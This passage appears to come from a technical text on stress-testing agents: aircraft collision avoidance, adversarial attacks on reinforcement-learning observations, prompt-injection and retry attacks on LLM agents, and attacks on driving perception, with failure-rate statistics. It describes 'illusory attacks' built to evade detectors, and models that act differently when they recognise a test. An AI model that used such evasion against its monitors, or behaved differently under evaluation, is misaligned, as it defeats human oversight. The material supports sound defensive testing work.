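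Lee and colleagues' search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. The starting positions were chosen to be dangerous and the search then chose the disturbances, so these figures do not estimate how often ACAS X fails. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found no near collisions. When the search found no near collision in an encounter, the researchers could not tell whether the encounter was safe or the search had missed one.

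The failures usually needed several things to go wrong together. In one, two aircraft turned towards each other and crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond to the first instruction, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, pairs of aircraft exchanged conflicting messages and all three received the same instruction, so they came closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

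The estimated likelihood of a failure is only as realistic as the model used to calculate it. In some of the near collisions, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues thought these cases were even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early traffic warnings that real pilots receive.

### An adversary that plans over the whole run

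In reinforcement learning, researchers have mostly studied adversaries that alter what the agent observes. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues defined a set $B(s)$ of observations that the adversary may show the agent when the true state is $s$, typically those within a small distance of it. For a fixed policy, the lowest expected reward the adversary can force from each state satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[ R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s') \big] .$$

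Here $\hat s$ is the false observation, $s'$ is the next true state and $\gamma \tilde V(s')$ is the reward still to come. The worst-case adversary may therefore let the agent take a harmless-looking action now if it leads to a much worse position later.

Many attacks alter an agent's observations without checking whether the changed actions lead to failure. For example, one attack in a 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues picks the alteration that changes the agent's action the most at each step. To defend against attacks on observations, they trained policies with a penalty for changing their actions when the observation changes slightly.

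The next paper by this group, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, tested these policies against an adversary that plans. For the adversary, the agent is just another part of the environment, so it can learn by ordinary reinforcement learning, earning a point whenever the agent loses one. It only needs to run the agent and does not need access to the agent's network. The table shows average total rewards over 50 runs for four simulated robots with policies trained under the penalty:

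| Robot | No attack | Largest change in action at each step | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 | 3,668 | 2,908 |
| Ant | 4,292 | 4,662 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,028 |

The learned adversary took away 41 per cent of the Ant policy's reward. The step-by-step attack, with alterations of the same maximum size, made that policy look completely robust, because it earned slightly more under that attack than under none. Hopper lost 28 per cent to the step-by-step attack and 71 per cent to the learned adversary. HalfCheetah held up much better, but even without an attack it earned only about half of the 7,117 points that an ordinary policy did. Ordinary policies did worst. The learned adversary made the ordinary Ant policy move in the wrong direction, and its reward fell from 5,687 to −872.

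A smoother network cannot fix every weakness of this kind. Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent to cross a small grid with traps, using a table of actions instead of a neural network. An adversary that could shift the agent's reported position by one square repeatedly made it walk into a trap. A policy that also used its earlier observations avoided almost all of the harm. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a valley with a short, narrow bridge and a long, wide one. In fog, the wide bridge is the safe choice, and an agent has to choose it before reaching the narrow one.

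Zhang and colleagues then alternated between training the agent and training the adversary, gave the agent a memory and kept the penalty. Under the strongest of six attacks, these policies scored 1,772, 3,239, 3,765 and 4,806 on the four robots, in the order of the table. All four scores are higher than the earlier policies' scores, but a better adversary could still lower them. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) presented one that did more damage in most cases, although it needs to know the agent's network. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), later studies kept finding attacks that worked on policies trained to be robust.

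### Attacks that look like normal operation

An adversary that only tries to lower the reward may give itself away, for instance by showing a pole at an angle that it could not have reached since the previous observation. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, studied adversaries that also avoid detection. They compare the sequences of observations and actions that the agent would experience with and without the attack, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. An *illusory attack* $\nu$ solves

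$$\min_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to } \mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P_\nu) \le \epsilon ,$$

where $P_0$ is the distribution without the attack and $P_\nu$ the distribution with it.

In the simplest example, a task lasts one step and starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two thirds of the time. The right action depends on the state. An ordinary attack always shows the agent the wrong state, which reduces its expected reward from 1 to 0. But the agent then sees A two thirds of the time, which reveals the attack after enough runs. An illusory attack always shows B when the state is A, and shows A half the time when the state is B, so the agent still sees A exactly a third of the time. The agent's expected reward is 1/6, so this attack does less damage than the ordinary one, but it is undetectable.

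In longer tasks, the adversary can show the agent a false starting state, then calculate how that state would change in response to the agent's actions and show it the resulting observations. Each observation follows correctly from the one before, but the agent is choosing actions for a simulated system while the real one fails.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested illusory attacks on four simulated control tasks, using a detector trained on normal runs and set to raise a false alarm 3 per cent of the time. The detector caught ordinary attacks nearly every time but rarely caught illusory ones. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks also noticed the ordinary attacks but did not reliably distinguish illusory attacks from normal runs. A study this small could have missed a moderate difference. Ordinary attacks did more damage when there was no detection, but illusory attacks did more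 when any detected attack was counted as harmless. Counting them this way assumes the agent can respond safely to an alarm.

No detector that sees only the agent's observations and actions can do better than guessing against a perfect illusory attack ($\epsilon = 0$), however long it monitors the agent. Detecting such an attack requires information that the adversary cannot alter, such as readings from a second sensor on a separate connection. If $\epsilon$ is above zero, evidence accumulates across runs, because the divergence over $n$ independent runs is $n$ times that of one run. A detector that combines many runs could therefore catch an attack that is too subtle to detect in any one of them. The attacks are also hard to carry out. In these experiments, the adversary knew how the environment worked and could change the observations by large amounts, and the researchers matched the limit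 $\epsilon$ to the detector's sensitivity.

### Dangerous drivers and multi-step attacks

Recent driving research looks for these disturbances in the behaviour of other road users. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), a generative model trained on driving data controls one vehicle in the nuPlan simulator and steers it towards dangerous situations. The planner driving the tested car can be of any kind, and the method needs no information about how it works. The two vehicles react to each other during the simulation, so any collision results from their interaction rather than a script.

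A generator that is rewarded only for collisions tends to produce drivers who behave unrealistically. *RCG* (2025) criticises earlier closed-loop methods for this and selects dangerous behaviour by its resemblance to real crashes. However, *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) notes that strict realism rules can make the adversary too harmless to be useful.

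*SaFeR* (2026) instead aims to exclude collisions that no driver could have avoided. It learns to estimate which situations the tested car can still escape, and limits the adversary to behaviour that keeps the car in those situations. If the estimate is wrong, the test may include impossible situations or leave out difficult ones that a good driver could handle.

For language-model agents, this kind of search is called *automated red-teaming*. Early methods looked for a single message that would produce a harmful reply. *There are Levels to It* (2025) instead treats a whole conversation as a reinforcement-learning problem, so the adversary can choose messages for their effect on later turns. *T-MAP* (2026) extends the search to agents that use tools. It looks for prompts that lead the agent through a complete harmful sequence of tool calls, and a language model judges whether the sequence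 caused the intended harm.

These searches also need to distinguish near misses from attempts that came nowhere close to causing a failure. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) trains its prompt-injection generator on how far the agent progressed along a malicious course of action. This measure plays the same role as the miss distance between two aircraft, but it is a less certain guide because an agent may take several steps towards the attacker's goal and still reliably refuse the last one.

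### The same failure many times over

Rewarding a search for any failure does not encourage it to find different kinds. Lee and colleagues had to sort their near collisions into groups by hand. They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, and the reverse. Each search started from 2,700 initial situations and kept the ten best runs from each situation. They found 28 near collisions in which only ACAS X failed, from 10 initial situations, and 39 in which only TCAS failed, from 22. The difference between the systems therefore looks much larger when the situations are counted instead of the runs.

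Some newer methods build variety into the search. *T-MAP* keeps an archive of the best attack in each category, so a successful attack of one kind cannot displace the others. *SIRAJ* (2025) lists different harmful outcomes, then writes several test cases for each. It produced 30 test cases for every combination of agent and safety category, and measured variety by the number of different sequences of tool calls, which averaged 28.4. Counting sequences is a better measure than comparing wording, but it can still overstate the number of weaknesses. An email assistant that obeys any order it reads might forward a message, delete it or reply to it. These three sequences have one cause, and one repair might stop them all. In driving, *PCASim* (2026) criticises some earlier generators for producing too little variety.

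### When the search finds nothing

When a search finds few failures, the agent may be robust or the search may be poor. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared search methods on DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses it to choose actions. Each method had the same number of trials to choose the type of attack and its settings. On 26 Atari games, the average normalised loss of reward was 0.45 with random choices, 0.50 with an existing automated method and 1.03 with *WMAttack*'s method, which starts with settings that worked on similar tasks and adjusts them after each trial. On 20 control tasks, the loss was 0.68 with *WMAttack*'s method and 0.35 with random choices.

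The agent was the same in every case, so a tester using only the weaker searches would have thought it about twice as robust. The comparison is somewhat uneven because *WMAttack* took up to twice as long to run. The size of the alterations was also one of the settings, so some of *WMAttack*'s advantage may come from larger alterations. The most effective type of attack differed between the games and the control tasks, which is a good reason to try several.

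A tester can measure the strength of a search by planting a known fault in the agent and checking how often the search finds it. For example, a tester could make an email assistant obey any message that contains a particular phrase, then run a red-teaming search without revealing the phrase. If the search rarely finds this fault, its failure to find others is weak evidence that the assistant is safe. A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one, so finding it is less informative than missing it.

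## Estimating how often an agent fails

Searching for disturbances that make an agent fail can show that it can fail, but not how often it will, because the disturbances are selected for the harm they do. To estimate how often it fails, the tester has to draw tasks, starting states and disturbances at random from a distribution that resembles real use. If the runs are independent and each fails with the same probability $p$, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, and a short calculation shows how tightly the count constrains $p$.

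### Intervals for a small number of runs

Suppose an agent completes $n = 300$ runs without a failure. With a true failure rate of $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

For 300 runs this is about 1 per cent, so an email assistant with this record that handles 10,000 messages a day might still mishandle 100 of them. The Decoder reports that no browser attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. By the same formula, the true rate could be as high as 2.3 per cent, and this limit holds only if the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that will be used against the model.

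In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) tested language-model agents that defend a small emulated company network against an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware. The agents read monitoring data and can request a network block. Ordinary software applies the block only if the agent's report has the required form and asks for a permitted action. The agents contained the attack at the first machine in 13 of 18 closed-loop trials. In the other five, the attacker infected seven machines and took four files.

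Thirteen successes in 18 trials give a success rate of 72 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent interval of about 47 to 90 per cent. If the true success rate were at the lower limit, the probability of 13 or more successes would be 2.5 per cent, and if it were at the upper limit, the probability of 13 or fewer would also be 2.5 per cent.

That interval treats the 18 trials as draws from one population, but they cover two agents and three language models, with three trials of each combination. GPT-5.2 contained the attack in all six of its trials and GPT-4o mini in two of six. For GPT-5.2 alone, the interval is 54 to 100 per cent. Barbieri and colleagues say that their counts do not support confidence intervals. Every trial repeated the same attack scenario, so the results measure variation between runs and provide very little evidence about other attackers.

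Half of the 36 planned trials never reached an agent because the model provider rejected the request, in some cases over an outdated model name. Leaving these trials out is reasonable when measuring how well the agents decide. Someone who relied on the defence would count an agent that never starts as a failure, which gives a success rate of 13 in 36, or 36 per cent, though a mistake like an outdated model name would normally be found before deployment.

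Repeating a task adds less information than adding a new one. If each task has $m$ runs and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same task, $n$ runs are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic reports two successful prompt injections in 2,800 attempts against agents that operate a computer screen. These were 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. With a correlation of just 0.1, they would be worth about 134 independent attempts.

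### Failures too rare to wait for

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Road traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its own rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. A larger fleet would cover the same distance sooner, but the earlier miles may no longer count after each software update.

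Simulated miles cost less than real ones, but estimating a failure rate takes just as many. An estimate of the rate to within 20 per cent needs about 96 failures, or about 96 million ordinary runs if one run in a million fails.

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous disturbances more common in the test and corrects for this afterwards. The tester draws each disturbance sequence $\mathbf{x}_i$ from a distribution $q$ instead of the natural distribution $g$, and weights each failure accordingly:

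$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}] \; \frac{g(\mathbf{x}_i)}{q(\mathbf{x}_i)} .$$

Suppose a car leaves its lane only if a strong gust hits it in each of four successive seconds, and each second has an independent 5 per cent chance of a gust. The probability of failure is $0.05^4$, or 1 in 160,000. If the simulator raises the chance of a gust to 50 per cent, one run in 16 fails. Weighting each failure by $(0.05/0.5)^4$, or 1 in 10,000, recovers the original probability of 1 in 160,000. A test of 1,600 such runs produces about 100 failures, which would take about 16 million ordinary runs.

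The estimate can be far too low if the tester overlooks a kind of failure. Suppose a tyre bursts in one run in 10,000, which also sends the car out of its lane, and the simulator leaves that frequency unchanged. About 85 per cent of the time, the 1,600 runs will include no burst tyre. The tester will then report a rate some 17 times too low, with a narrow confidence interval around it. Testers can reduce this risk by searching for failures first and making sure that $q$ covers every kind they find.

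*Splitting* copies the runs that come closest to failing, without changing the distribution of disturbances. To estimate how often a car drifts 0.735 m and leaves its lane, the tester starts 1,000 runs and saves the state of each one that drifts 0.2 m. The tester then starts 1,000 new runs from those states, with fresh random disturbances, and saves the ones that reach 0.4 m. The tester repeats this step for 0.6 m and 0.735 m. If a tenth of the runs at each of the four stages reach the next distance, the estimated failure rate is $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. This takes 4,000 partial runs, whereas ordinary sampling would need roughly 280,000 full runs for similar precision.

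Splitting relies on failures building up gradually. It also requires saving and copying the state of a run, which is easy in a sandbox, but it would still help little with an email assistant that behaves normally until one tool call deletes the mailbox.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole traffic scenes. They trained the surrounding vehicles to drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments. Most moments in ordinary driving have no bearing on a crash, so they removed those from the training data. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated vehicles. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. As in adaptive stress testing, the result is only as realistic as the model of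 normal conditions, and further runs will not reveal an error in that model.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) later applied importance sampling to small language models, to estimate how often random inputs lead to one particular output when that output is too rare for ordinary sampling to find. Importance sampling was more accurate than ordinary sampling, but the paper used it only for single outputs, not whole runs of an agent.

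### When an attacker can try again

An attacker who fails once may simply repeat the attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k .$$

A success rate of 5 per cent per attempt becomes 40 per cent in ten attempts and 99 per cent in a hundred.

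In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how retries affect attacks on AI agents. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the test, which used AgentDojo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and five attacker goals, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. The attacks' average success rate rose from 57 per cent with one attempt to 80 per cent with 25. If every attempt independently had a 57 per cent chance of success, the rate would reach 82 per cent after two attempts.

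Later models show the same pattern. The Decoder reports figures for Claude Opus 4.5 against strong attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, and VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The Fable 5 figures come from Anthropic's September system card. The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula |
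|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AgentDojo | 57% | 80% after 25 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.6% | 6.5% after 15 | 9% |

The real rates are lower mainly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks succeed 10 per cent of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is 5 per cent. The average chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 33 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if every task had the same 5 per cent rate, and it can never exceed 50 per cent however many attempts are made. Any variation between tasks lowers the average in this way, because the chance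 that all $k$ attempts fail, $(1-p)^k$, is a convex function of $p$. CAISI recommends reporting each attacker goal separately, partly for this reason and partly because some goals do much more harm than others. An attack that rarely succeeds but steals a user's files may matter more than a common one that sends a harmless email.

Attempts at the same task can also depend on each other. Repeating an attack gains little if the agent responds nearly the same way every time, and nothing if the system locks the attacker out after a failure. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on others, where they succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the strongest existing attack.

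A tester who has recorded $n$ attempts at a task, $c$ of them successful, can estimate the success rate for any smaller number $k$ without assuming that all tasks are alike:

$$\hat P_k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} .$$

This is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the record include at least one success. With four successes in 200 attempts, the chance is 19 per cent for $k = 10$. The tester calculates it for each task and averages the results.

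On the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic reports attack success rates against Claude Fable 5.1 of 0.1 per cent after one attempt, 0.7 per cent after ten and 1.0 per cent after 15. The best model from another developer had a rate of 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts. The benchmark's attacks are fixed texts that had already worked on several models. Anthropic also reports results for Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that trains on the test scenarios. A new version of Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 57 per cent of its attempts succeeded without extra safeguards, and 13 per cent succeeded when probes checked tool results for injected instructions. However, the probes only reduced the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded from 38 to 36.

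The probes blocked most attempts but would have done little to stop an attacker with 200 tries and this much knowledge of the target. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually have neither, and that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. The success rate per attempt matters more for an attacker who sends one email to each of 1,000 users. At a rate of 2 per cent, the expected number of victims is 20, whether or not the attempts are independent.

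### Comparing two defences on the same tasks

Testing two defences on the same tasks removes much of the variation that makes small tests inconclusive. If an agent is tested on a separate random set of 100 tasks for each defence, and fails 20 with defence A and 12 with defence B, the difference of 8 percentage points has a margin of error of about 10, so it could easily be chance.

Now suppose both defences were tested on the same tasks, and the agent failed ten tasks whichever defence was used, ten only with A and two only with B. Only the 12 tasks where the results differed help show which defence is better. If A and B were equally good, each of those tasks would be equally likely to favour either one. A split at least as uneven as ten to two would then have a probability of about 4 per cent, which is reasonable evidence for B. This is called McNemar's test.

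A paired test can settle some comparisons even when only the totals are available. Shade's older version broke 31 of the 40 coding scenarios with Fable 5.1 unprotected and 18 after Anthropic added the probes. Only nine scenarios were safe without the probes, so at most nine can have become vulnerable with them, in which case 22 became safe. Even in that case, which is the least favourable to the probes, a split at least that uneven would occur only 3 per cent of the time if the probes made no difference. For Claude Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning, the number of broken scenarios rose from four to seven with the probes. That rise is not convincing under any possible split, because even the most lopsided one, with three scenarios becoming vulnerable and none becoming safe, would occur a quarter of the time by chance.

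In a simulator, the tester can also give both runs the same random seeds, so that the same gusts and drivers appear in each. Each source of randomness needs its own seed, because otherwise one extra random draw by the agent shifts all the later ones, and the two runs no longer face the same weather. A seed rarely fixes a language model's output, so with language models it is better to run each task several times with each defence and compare the averages.

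*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a matched design to study decoys that lure automated attackers into an isolated copy of a system. In its first experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 attacked each task once under each of three conditions, for a total of 120 runs. With only one run per condition, a failed attack on a particular task could be due to the decoy or to chance, but the totals across tasks are still comparable. In two later experiments with another attacker, the time limit was 1,200 seconds per task in one condition and 1,500 in the other two, so the extra time could explain some of the difference between those conditions.

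### How an estimate goes out of date

An estimated failure rate applies to the attacker, tasks, model and surrounding software used in the test. When Gray Swan replaced the older Shade attacker with the new one, the success rate per attempt against Opus 5 rose from 3 to 91 per cent on the same 40 scenarios. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the old attacker but less safe against the new one.

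Revising a benchmark has a similar effect. The Decoder reported that Opus 5's failure rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8 per cent for the same model, but on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and with classifiers switched on that pass some requests to an older model.

Those classifiers also make it harder to tell which model an estimate describes. In the new coding test, about 64 per cent of the requests to Fable 5.1 went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Every successful attack was among those requests, not the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifiers may have diverted the most dangerous requests, so this does not show that Fable 5.1 is immune. If Anthropic changed the classifiers or Opus 4.8, the 57 per cent figure would no longer apply, even if Fable 5.1 stayed the same.

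If only the mix of tasks changes, the tester can reweight the old results. For example, an agent that fails 1 per cent of reading tasks and 10 per cent of sending tasks will fail 1.9 per cent of tasks overall in a test with nine reading tasks for every sending task, but 5.5 per cent for a user who does equal numbers of both. If the model changes, the tester has to run new tests, ideally on the old tasks, so that the two models can be compared task by task.

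How often an agent fails in use also depends on how often it meets an attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect injections succeeded in 3.77 per cent of OpenAI's test attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that this is not the probability of a breach in real use. At that success rate, if one task in 1,000 contained such an attack, about one task in 27,000 would end in a breach.

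Developers can get closer to real use by simulating it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on staff use of Codex, the company's coding agent. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the simulation covered more than 54,000 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers' tasks may differ from those of staff, and the count depends on what the warning system can detect.

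More runs narrow a confidence interval, but they do not help if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Anthropic looked for internal signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 had taken a situation for a test and let this influence a choice. It found them in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Anthropic says little about how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

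## Input-level defences in vehicles and reinforcement-learning agents

Developers usually judge an input-level defence by its results on single inputs, such as the share of altered images in which a detector still finds the stop sign. Researchers have compared such results with what happens over whole runs for vehicles, game-playing programs and robots. Some closed-loop systems are much safer than one would expect from the single-input results, and others are much more fragile.

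### Missed detections and missed stop signs

A self-driving car acts on objects tracked across successive camera frames. An object detector draws a box around every vehicle or sign in each frame, and a tracker links the boxes into a path for each object. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe a recommended configuration for a camera that records 30 frames per second in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*. The tracker starts following an object once the detector has found it in six consecutive frames, and drops it only after 60 frames without a detection. During a gap in detection, the tracker predicts the object's position from the object's estimated speed.

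An attacker who wants to hide an object therefore has to fool the detector for two seconds without a break. Jia and colleagues put the required success rate at over 98 per cent of frames, which no attack had reached at the time. Even that may be too low, because if frames were independent, an attack that worked on 98.3 per cent of them would succeed on 60 in a row only 36 per cent of the time.

They then designed an attack on the tracker. It makes the detector report an object slightly to one side of its true position, so the tracker infers a false speed and follows a path that the object never takes. In 20 video clips, altering three frames was enough nearly every time, whereas hiding the object for three frames worked in at most 25 per cent of cases. Because the tracker tolerates missed detections, it can keep following the false path for two seconds after the attack stops. The real object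 can go untracked for a fifth of a second.

An input filter has to be much stronger against the attack that needs three successes in a row than against the one that needs 60. Suppose the filter lowers the attacker's chance of success on each frame, independently of the others. To keep the chance of a full run below 1 per cent, it has to bring the success rate per frame down to about 22 per cent for a run of three, but only to about 93 per cent for a run of 60.

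Jia and colleagues used recorded clips, so they could not show whether a car would have crashed. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers less than 3 m in a fifth of a second. A two-second error that makes a parked vehicle seem to pull out could be more dangerous, because the car might brake hard in front of other traffic.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested attacks on stop-sign detection in closed loop in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. They printed stop signs carrying published attacks, filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. In a simulator, they deleted detections at random at the measured rates while a tracker, a planner and a controller drove the car. The most effective attack made its detector miss the sign in 71 per cent of frames. Yet the car stopped at the line in every run, at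 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, under all five combinations of attack and detector. Each combination had 30 runs, so its true violation rate could still be as high as 10 per cent.

The average over all frames was misleading because it included distances where missing the sign doesn't affect whether the car stops in time. A car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 m to stop, so the tracker must have found the sign before the car gets that close. Between 15 and 20 m, one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90 per cent of frames. The attacks worked best from far away, where the sign is small and the car still has plenty of time to detect it.

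Wang and colleagues then optimised the attacks for the critical distances, which lie between the braking distance and the furthest point at which the detector can normally detect a sign. Each arrow in the table goes from the original attack to the redesigned one. The original attacks caused no violations at any of the speeds shown.

| Detector | Frames missed, all distances | Frames missed, critical distances | Violations after the redesign |
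|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71% → 88% | 33% → 85% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3 | 53% → 70% | 34% → 66% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 |
| YOLOv5 | 41% → 62% | 27% → 57% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30, 100% at 35 |

For YOLOv5, the share of missed frames rose by 21 percentage points, while violations at 35 miles per hour rose from none to all ten runs. A developer who tracked only the overall miss rate would have seen a moderate change. The table leaves out speeds at which the car sometimes passed the sign even without an attack. These failures are hard to reconcile with the first experiment, which reports none at the same speeds.

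The attack's success also depended on how hard the car could brake. In a further test at 35 miles per hour, the original attack on YOLOv5 never caused a violation when the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared. At 3.4 metres per second squared, it caused violations in 20 per cent of runs under one common tracker setting and 50 per cent under another.

Stop signs also seem to be a favourable case for the car. Wang and colleagues tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians. It led to collisions in 47 per cent of runs on average, and a redesigned version did so in 82 per cent. Deleting detections independently from each frame may also make the car look safer than it is, because a pattern that hides an object in one frame probably hides it in the next, and long gaps make a tracker lose the object.

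### Guarantees for one input and for a whole run

Randomised smoothing offers a proof instead of a test result. For a single image, the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. Suppose that the classifier gives this answer with probability $p$ under the noise. If an attacker alters the image by a total of $B$, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, the probability is still at least

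$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The answer therefore cannot change while this value stays above one half.

This proof fails in a loop because the adversary can react to the noise. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a run of two steps. If the agent's first action shows whether the noise pushed its first observation up or down, the adversary can choose the direction of its second alteration accordingly. On a plot of the two noisy observations, runs without an adversary form a round cloud, and this strategy splits the cloud instead of shifting it as a whole.

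Their new proof shows that an adversary's ability to react does not make the worst case any worse. Over all possible games, no adversary can push the probability lower than one that uses its whole budget on the first observation, in a fixed direction. That adversary only moves the cloud, so the same formula holds, where $p$ is now the probability that a whole run reaches a given score under noise and $B$ is the budget for the run. An agent that wins 90 per cent of noisy games is certain to win at least 78 per cent under attack if $B$ is half of $\sigma$, 61 per cent if the two are equal and 24 per cent if $B$ is twice $\sigma$. Kumar and colleagues also constructed a game in which an adversary lowers the probability to exactly this bound, so improving the formula would require assumptions about the game.

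These budgets are small for images. A frame of Pong is 84 by 84 pixels, and a round lasts about 100 steps. If $B$ equals the noise level $\sigma$ and the attacker alters every pixel of every frame equally, each pixel can change by only $\sigma/840$. An attacker who alters only a few pixels in a few frames can change each of them much more.

The method, called policy smoothing, adds little computation when the agent runs, because the agent needs only one noisy copy of each observation. Beforehand, though, the agent must be trained with noise and play 10,000 games to estimate its scores. In one-round Pong and a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed average score was higher than the score undefended agents achieved under attack. In full games of Pong, however, the guarantees did not hold up as the game got longer. The smoothed agents also did much better under attack than their guarantee, though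 Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the bound was loose or their attack was weak.

In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) show that the guarantee weakens as runs get longer. They limit the alteration at each step to $\varepsilon$, which gives a total budget of $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ over $H$ steps. If $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, the guaranteed median score after 100 steps is one that 84 per cent of undisturbed noisy runs exceed. After 900 steps, 99.9 per cent exceed it, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. *CROP* also bounds the average score, but more loosely. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later proposed bounding the average directly by optimisation.

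*CROP* has a second approach for games without randomness. At each step, it averages the agent's estimated value of each action over many noisy copies of the observation. The gap between the best action's average and the others shows how large an alteration must be to make the agent switch actions. For a given $\varepsilon$, the program lists every action that an adversary could cause, follows each branch to the end of the game and reports the lowest total reward. This avoids the penalty for longer games, but the number of branches can grow very rapidly, and averaging at every step takes far more computing time than policy smoothing.

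In the road-crossing game Freeway, the lower bound from this search matched the reward under an actual attack over a wide range of $\varepsilon$, but in Pong the search gave a useful bound only for small alterations. Freeway agents also tolerated noise with $\sigma$ up to 1.0, while the suitable range in Pong was about 0.01 to 0.03. More noise barely improved the guarantees for Freeway agents with ordinary training, but steadily improved them for agents trained to keep their actions stable under altered observations. Smoothing therefore seems to work best on policies that are already fairly robust, in games where mistakes matter less.

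### Legal moves that beat Go programs

None of these guarantees covers an opponent who plays the game without altering the observations. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture groups of stones by enclosing them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program in 2022, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. At 4,096 visits, it was already much stronger than the best human players.

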